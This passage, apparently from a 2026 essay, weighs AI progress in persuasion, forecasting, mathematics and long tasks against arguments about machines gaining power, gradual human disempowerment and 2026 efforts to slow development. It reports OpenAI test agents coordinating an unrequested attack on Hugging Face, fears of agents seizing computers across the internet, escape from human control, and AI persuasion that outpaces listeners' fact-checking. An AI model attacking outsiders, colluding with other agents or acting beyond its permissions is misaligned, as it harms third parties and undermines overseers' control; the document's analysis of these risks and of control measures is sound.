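Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. No individual human persuader did clearly better than the AI.

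In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

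None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which covered only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and they had already set aside a test that involved giving up £20, so one involving £1 would not count either. In a direct test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something like empty their savings accounts, which no ethics committee would approve. Evidence may have to come from records of fraud instead.

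The experiments do undermine the reason behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was that people were already almost as persuasive as anyone could be. Even with preparation, coaching and cash prizes, world-champion debaters were well short of the limit, at least in typed conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them.

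### Mathematics, puzzles and long tasks

Mathematics involves less of the uncertainty that limits forecasters, because a proof is either valid or not. The research group Epoch AI collected a set of extremely hard problems called FrontierMath Tier 4. The best AI system solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the only problem left that no AI had solved.

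A test like this uses problems whose answers somebody already knows. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that go beyond such problems. One is a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It concerns whether a smooth flow pushed by an outside force can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also published a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

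AI has also improved quickly at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players have to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI scored 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for that model from the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

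The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its record of what has happened. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, so it is the fair score for comparing models. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what its model keeps in working memory. A company that wants the puzzles solved would reasonably use the better harness. Either way, people were supposed to be especially good at discovering rules from a little experience, and most of their lead on this test disappeared in six months.

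The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reported one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

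METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. If a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test cannot show how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed. A model that succeeds half the time is also a long way from being able to work unsupervised. If a project had five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the mistakes, the chance of completing all five would be

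0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent.

### What people still add

Research requires judgment about which questions and results are worth having, as well as correct technical steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The experiment covered only two cases, and stronger models have appeared since, but it suggests that people can still contribute to research after its technical work is automated.

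OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Better reasoning also does not always make a model more useful. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thought GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in early December, was intelligent but had become worse in many practical ways.

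Few studies compare AI alone with people who use AI, and the best-known ones used much older systems. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written case histories. Doctors with ordinary reference material scored 74 percent, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the first group, or about 90. The human contribution was therefore

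Δ = 76 − 90 = −14 points.

The doctors would have scored higher by copying the AI's answers. But they could not have known this in advance, and a written case leaves out the work of questioning and examining a patient.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked at 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone was better, as when a chess player overrules a stronger program. People and AI did better together at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

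The Metaculus tournament may offer a more recent comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the ten professionals did so, the tournament compared people using AI with AI alone, and the two performed almost equally well. Combining the professionals' forecasts with the bots' might still be useful, since two equally accurate teams can make different mistakes.

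### What speed explains

Hackenburg and colleagues tested directly whether speed was behind AI's lead in persuasion. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would have taken

294 × 95 / 54 ≈ 517 seconds,

or more than eight and a half minutes. The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

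At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed people's minds more. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. The AI may therefore have benefited from its listeners' limits as well as its rivals', because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

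This result counts against the view that speed rarely matters. Before the experiment, few people would have grouped a conversation about policy with chess or controlling a nuclear reactor as a task that requires speed. Other jobs that seem to depend on judgement may also depend on how much someone can read or write in the time available.

But speed does not fully explain the AI's performance, because even at a human pace it was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after coaching.

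Forecasting shows a similar mixture. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. *Telling the Future* argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, and that an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Developers can also test a bot repeatedly on old questions by giving it information only up to a past date, which they cannot do with people who remember how an election turned out. Speed alone cannot explain why bots drew level with professional forecasters, because bots were already fast in 2025, when the professionals beat them easily.

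Speed and memory do not fully explain the gains in mathematics and on the puzzles either. AI systems already worked much faster than any mathematician when they could solve only 5 percent of the FrontierMath problems. Longer reasoning on each problem, which is partly a benefit of speed, may explain some of the improvement, but a system that keeps trying bad ideas gains little from trying them quickly. On the puzzles, a different way of managing memory raised the same model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, but memory does not account for the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent.

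Speed alone achieves the most in software. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, or more than 35,000 lines a day. Competent programmers could have done the same work, but far more slowly.

Adding bots to a forecasting team helped only up to a point. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because the extra bots were weaker forecasters. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the −0.3 of the best ten. These teams combined different bots, but a thousand copies of one mediocre forecaster would tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers would leave those mistakes in place.

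## Whether the more capable end up in charge

The premise that the most capable minds tend to gain control needs evidence beyond their capability. Even a machine that forecast elections better than anyone would have no power over them until somebody acted on its forecasts.

The usual evidence that the more capable end up in charge comes from other animals. A brown bear can easily kill an unarmed person, yet people decide how many bears may live in a forest and which ones to shoot for coming too close to town. People have this control because of rifles, maps and wildlife agencies, all of which took intelligence to produce.

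Sutton generalizes this in the last step of his argument, claiming that the most intelligent things will inevitably gain resources and power. In *Richard Sutton*, his interview with Patel, he uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". On that definition the claim is plausible, because money, land and allies help with almost any goal. But this reasoning applies only to systems with goals, and Sutton denies that today's language models have any. Gaining resources also doesn't guarantee control, since a company can grow very rich without governing the country it operates in.

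### Clever people and shared knowledge

Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely related. For centuries, kings inherited their thrones. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists on the American atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering detailed surrender terms. Although these scientists had helped make the bomb, politicians and generals decided what to do with it.

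This is a good reason to doubt that a small advantage in intelligence brings power, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large one does. Szilard was much closer in ability to Truman than either was to a bear, and he could not make a million copies of himself. He also depended on the government for money and laboratories. AI systems depend on people in the same way, at least for now.

Another objection is that humans did not come to dominate other animals by individual cleverness. Patel describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No one could work out all these steps alone, and a brilliant stranger who didn't know them would probably starve. People learned them over many generations by copying their elders and making small changes.

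Henrich's account explains how people gained power, but it doesn't show that machines cannot gain it the same way. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written down, and copies of a model can share what they learn more directly than hunters can.

Machines can also cooperate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Nearly 700 agents reportedly took part (AFP, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He says they hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more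 capable group could take over computers across the whole internet. The incident is evidence that AI agents can work together against outsiders, but not that they could keep any power they gained.

### Keeping ability apart from power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of human control into two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and humans lose control as that power grows. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good aims instead.

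Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor describe for keeping AI under human control are ordinary. One is to limit what a system can access. An AI system that schedules a hospital's operations, for example, does not need access to the hospital's bank account. Another is to halt activity when something goes wrong, as stock markets do with circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply. Markets adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try out AI systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones, so that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would not be put in charge of a factory.

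In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies will usually want to stay in control of AI because mistakes are expensive. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, and it lost its licence and fell behind. But they admit that this incentive has not worked well for social media. A car crash happens at a known time and involves a known manufacturer, whereas a teenager's unhappiness may have many causes besides the app on her phone. A slow loss of human influence would also be hard to trace, since there might be no single event to investigate.

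Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission because in combat a few seconds can determine who survives, so armies may have the strongest reasons to let machines make decisions. They list concentration of power among the serious risks of AI. A dictator who used AI to watch every citizen would gain power from the AI's abilities without the AI gaining any.

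They also concede that a person cannot approve every decision an AI system makes. Either the person would start approving decisions without examining them, or a competitor with fewer checks would win. They prefer audits and automatic monitoring, and expect the risk of accidents to discourage companies from handing over too much control. That risk will discourage companies less if AI systems become more reliable than the people who supervise them, and companies might then give up control because doing so worked well.

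### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control in this way without any AI system trying to seize it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they need human work and thought to function. If machines could replace people, the influence that comes from being needed would disappear, and deliberate steering would become less effective.

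In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. People usually have money to spend because their work is useful to somebody. Firms that keep human managers in charge may lose to firms whose AI systems decide faster. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave employers more dependent on machines.

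People might not notice the loss at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then raises production to 1,000, but the workers' share falls to 6 percent:

0.60 × 100 = 0.06 × 1,000 = 60.

Workers can buy as much as before, but businesses have much less reason to make what those workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would follow if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggled to afford food and housing.

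However, somebody would own the machines. The profits from them would go to shareholders, and governments could tax those profits and share out the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but think owners might be unable to oversee AI systems that worked too quickly and on too large a scale. An investor who lost money every time she overruled her AI adviser would soon stop overruling it. She would still choose how to spend the profits, so she would have much more power than a worker who had lost their job.

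One argument about culture is that ideas are like living things that need human hosts. Harmful ideas can spread, but an idea that destroys the people who hold it tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation without any believers. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

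States depend on people for taxes, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues say this is one reason governments educated their citizens and gave them political rights. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and defended itself with machines would have less need to do either. Some oil-rich states already resemble this, taxing their citizens little and giving them little say in government. Norway, though, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state no longer depends on its people for money, but Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

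Changes in one area can also make the others worse. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect those workers and to pay for AI systems that win over voters. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine the gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is questionable because people losing their jobs would still have votes, at least for a while, and could use them to interrupt the progress. Laws can also survive competition. Many countries banned child labour even though factories that employed children had lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those countries needed healthy, educated workers and soldiers. If that need made the laws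 possible, people would have to act before it disappears.

The process does not seem to have gone far. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) reports that 88 percent of the organisations in one survey used AI somewhere in 2025, but the share using AI agents was below 10 percent in almost every business function. Generative AI accounted for 5.7 percent of working hours by August of that year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent for American workers a year earlier. The estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest rapid growth from a low level. Using a chatbot for an hour is also very different from giving it the authority to hire people or spend money.

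### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

The first step of Sutton's argument is that humanity has no unified point of view. If that is right, people may see the danger coming and still be unable to stop. The best test of this claim so far came in the last few months of 2026.

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay that links to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and uses the same phrase for its goal. He did so because AI was speeding up its own development and because he thought a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were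 then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce that danger.

Governments responded within weeks but made no binding rules. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as the title of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) suggests. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) had reported that China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Eleven days later, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue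 amid AI tensions* (2026). A dialogue is much less than an agreement on limits, but it shows that rivals can cooperate a little without agreeing on how to run the world.

Companies also held back some of their own work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to working on alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

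Six weeks is short compared with the speed of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all its work stopped for six weeks and then continued at that rate, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in

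(52 − 6) × 2 = 92 weeks.

Only part of the work stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when training starts. It still argues that something was delayed, because the company also described the delay in its prospectus for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions new models from OpenAI and Google in the same month.

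A company acting alone cannot wait much longer than this without falling behind its rivals. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

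The media scholar David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei compares independent evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments can punish the banks. Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a rule, evaluators would catch it with probability *d*, and the fine would be *F*. Breaking the rule pays unless

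*d* × *F* > *G*.

If a company would gain $1 billion from a violation and the evaluators catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter it. With no fine, even perfect monitoring would deter only companies that feared for their reputation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks for laws that would impose such penalties. Under these laws, regulators could block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could build its own successor without human involvement. Even if training took no time, that wait would allow only about four to six generations of such models a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26.

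On the same day, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed limiting how much more intelligent AI may become than people, and relaxing the limit as safety measures improve and people become more capable. He thinks even a system with the right aims could escape human control. His proposal would limit capability itself, rather than what a capable system may do, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. OpenAI suggests basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure, but a model can predict text well without being able to run a company, so the limit might restrict the wrong systems.

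In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubts that governments legislate quickly enough. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Inevitable or chosen

Sutton's first step is true of 2026. No authority could order every AI developer to stop, and the United States, China and the companies disagreed about whether anyone should. But people can agree to stop one activity without sharing a unified view of the world. Countries that agreed on very little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out the refrigerants and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Their task was easier because manufacturers could find substitutes and nobody expected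 the chemicals to provide a military advantage. Stopping AI development would be easier in one respect, because fewer organisations build the most advanced AI than make refrigerators.

The pauses show that developers can choose their pace, but not that anyone can prevent machines from eventually surpassing people, since every company that paused meant to continue. Amodei says that the risks of AI depend on human choices, yet he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence by taking part in it. OpenAI's leaders say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Succession would not be inevitable if every developer kept such a promise, but if even one broke it, the others' restraint might only change who built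 superintelligence first.

Sutton's fourth step has less support than his first. Machines have gained abilities very quickly, but nearly all their power still consists of tasks and access that people gave them and can take away. Competition puts anyone who takes them away at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage will grow as businesses and armies rely more on machines. A loss of human control is therefore a serious possibility, but it is not inevitable, because it depends on laws and decisions.

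### Whether succession would be good

Predicting that machines will replace people does not imply approving of it, just as an astronomer who predicts that the Sun will engulf the Earth is not recommending it. Someone could expect machines to replace people and regret it, or hope for it while doubting that it will happen.

Sutton expects succession and encourages people to think positively about it. He sees it as one of four great stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He thinks people should be proud of starting this, and should not feel entitled to run the future because they were here first.

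A later stage is not necessarily better, though. The stars will eventually burn out, for example, and that will not be an improvement. Sutton's stages describe how complicated things develop, but whether designed minds would be good depends on what they do and perhaps on whether they can feel anything.

Patel accepts all four steps of Sutton's argument but does not share his confidence. Patel's example of the Nazis applies here too, since calling machines our offspring would not make their values acceptable. He also compares the situation to Russia in the early twentieth century, when someone who thought the tsar was ruling badly had good reason to want change but would have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

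The gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably not meet Sutton's own standard that change should be voluntary. A shopkeeper who wanted to keep her human staff might have to replace them with AI because a competitor had replaced his, and he might have done so only because he expected her to do the same.
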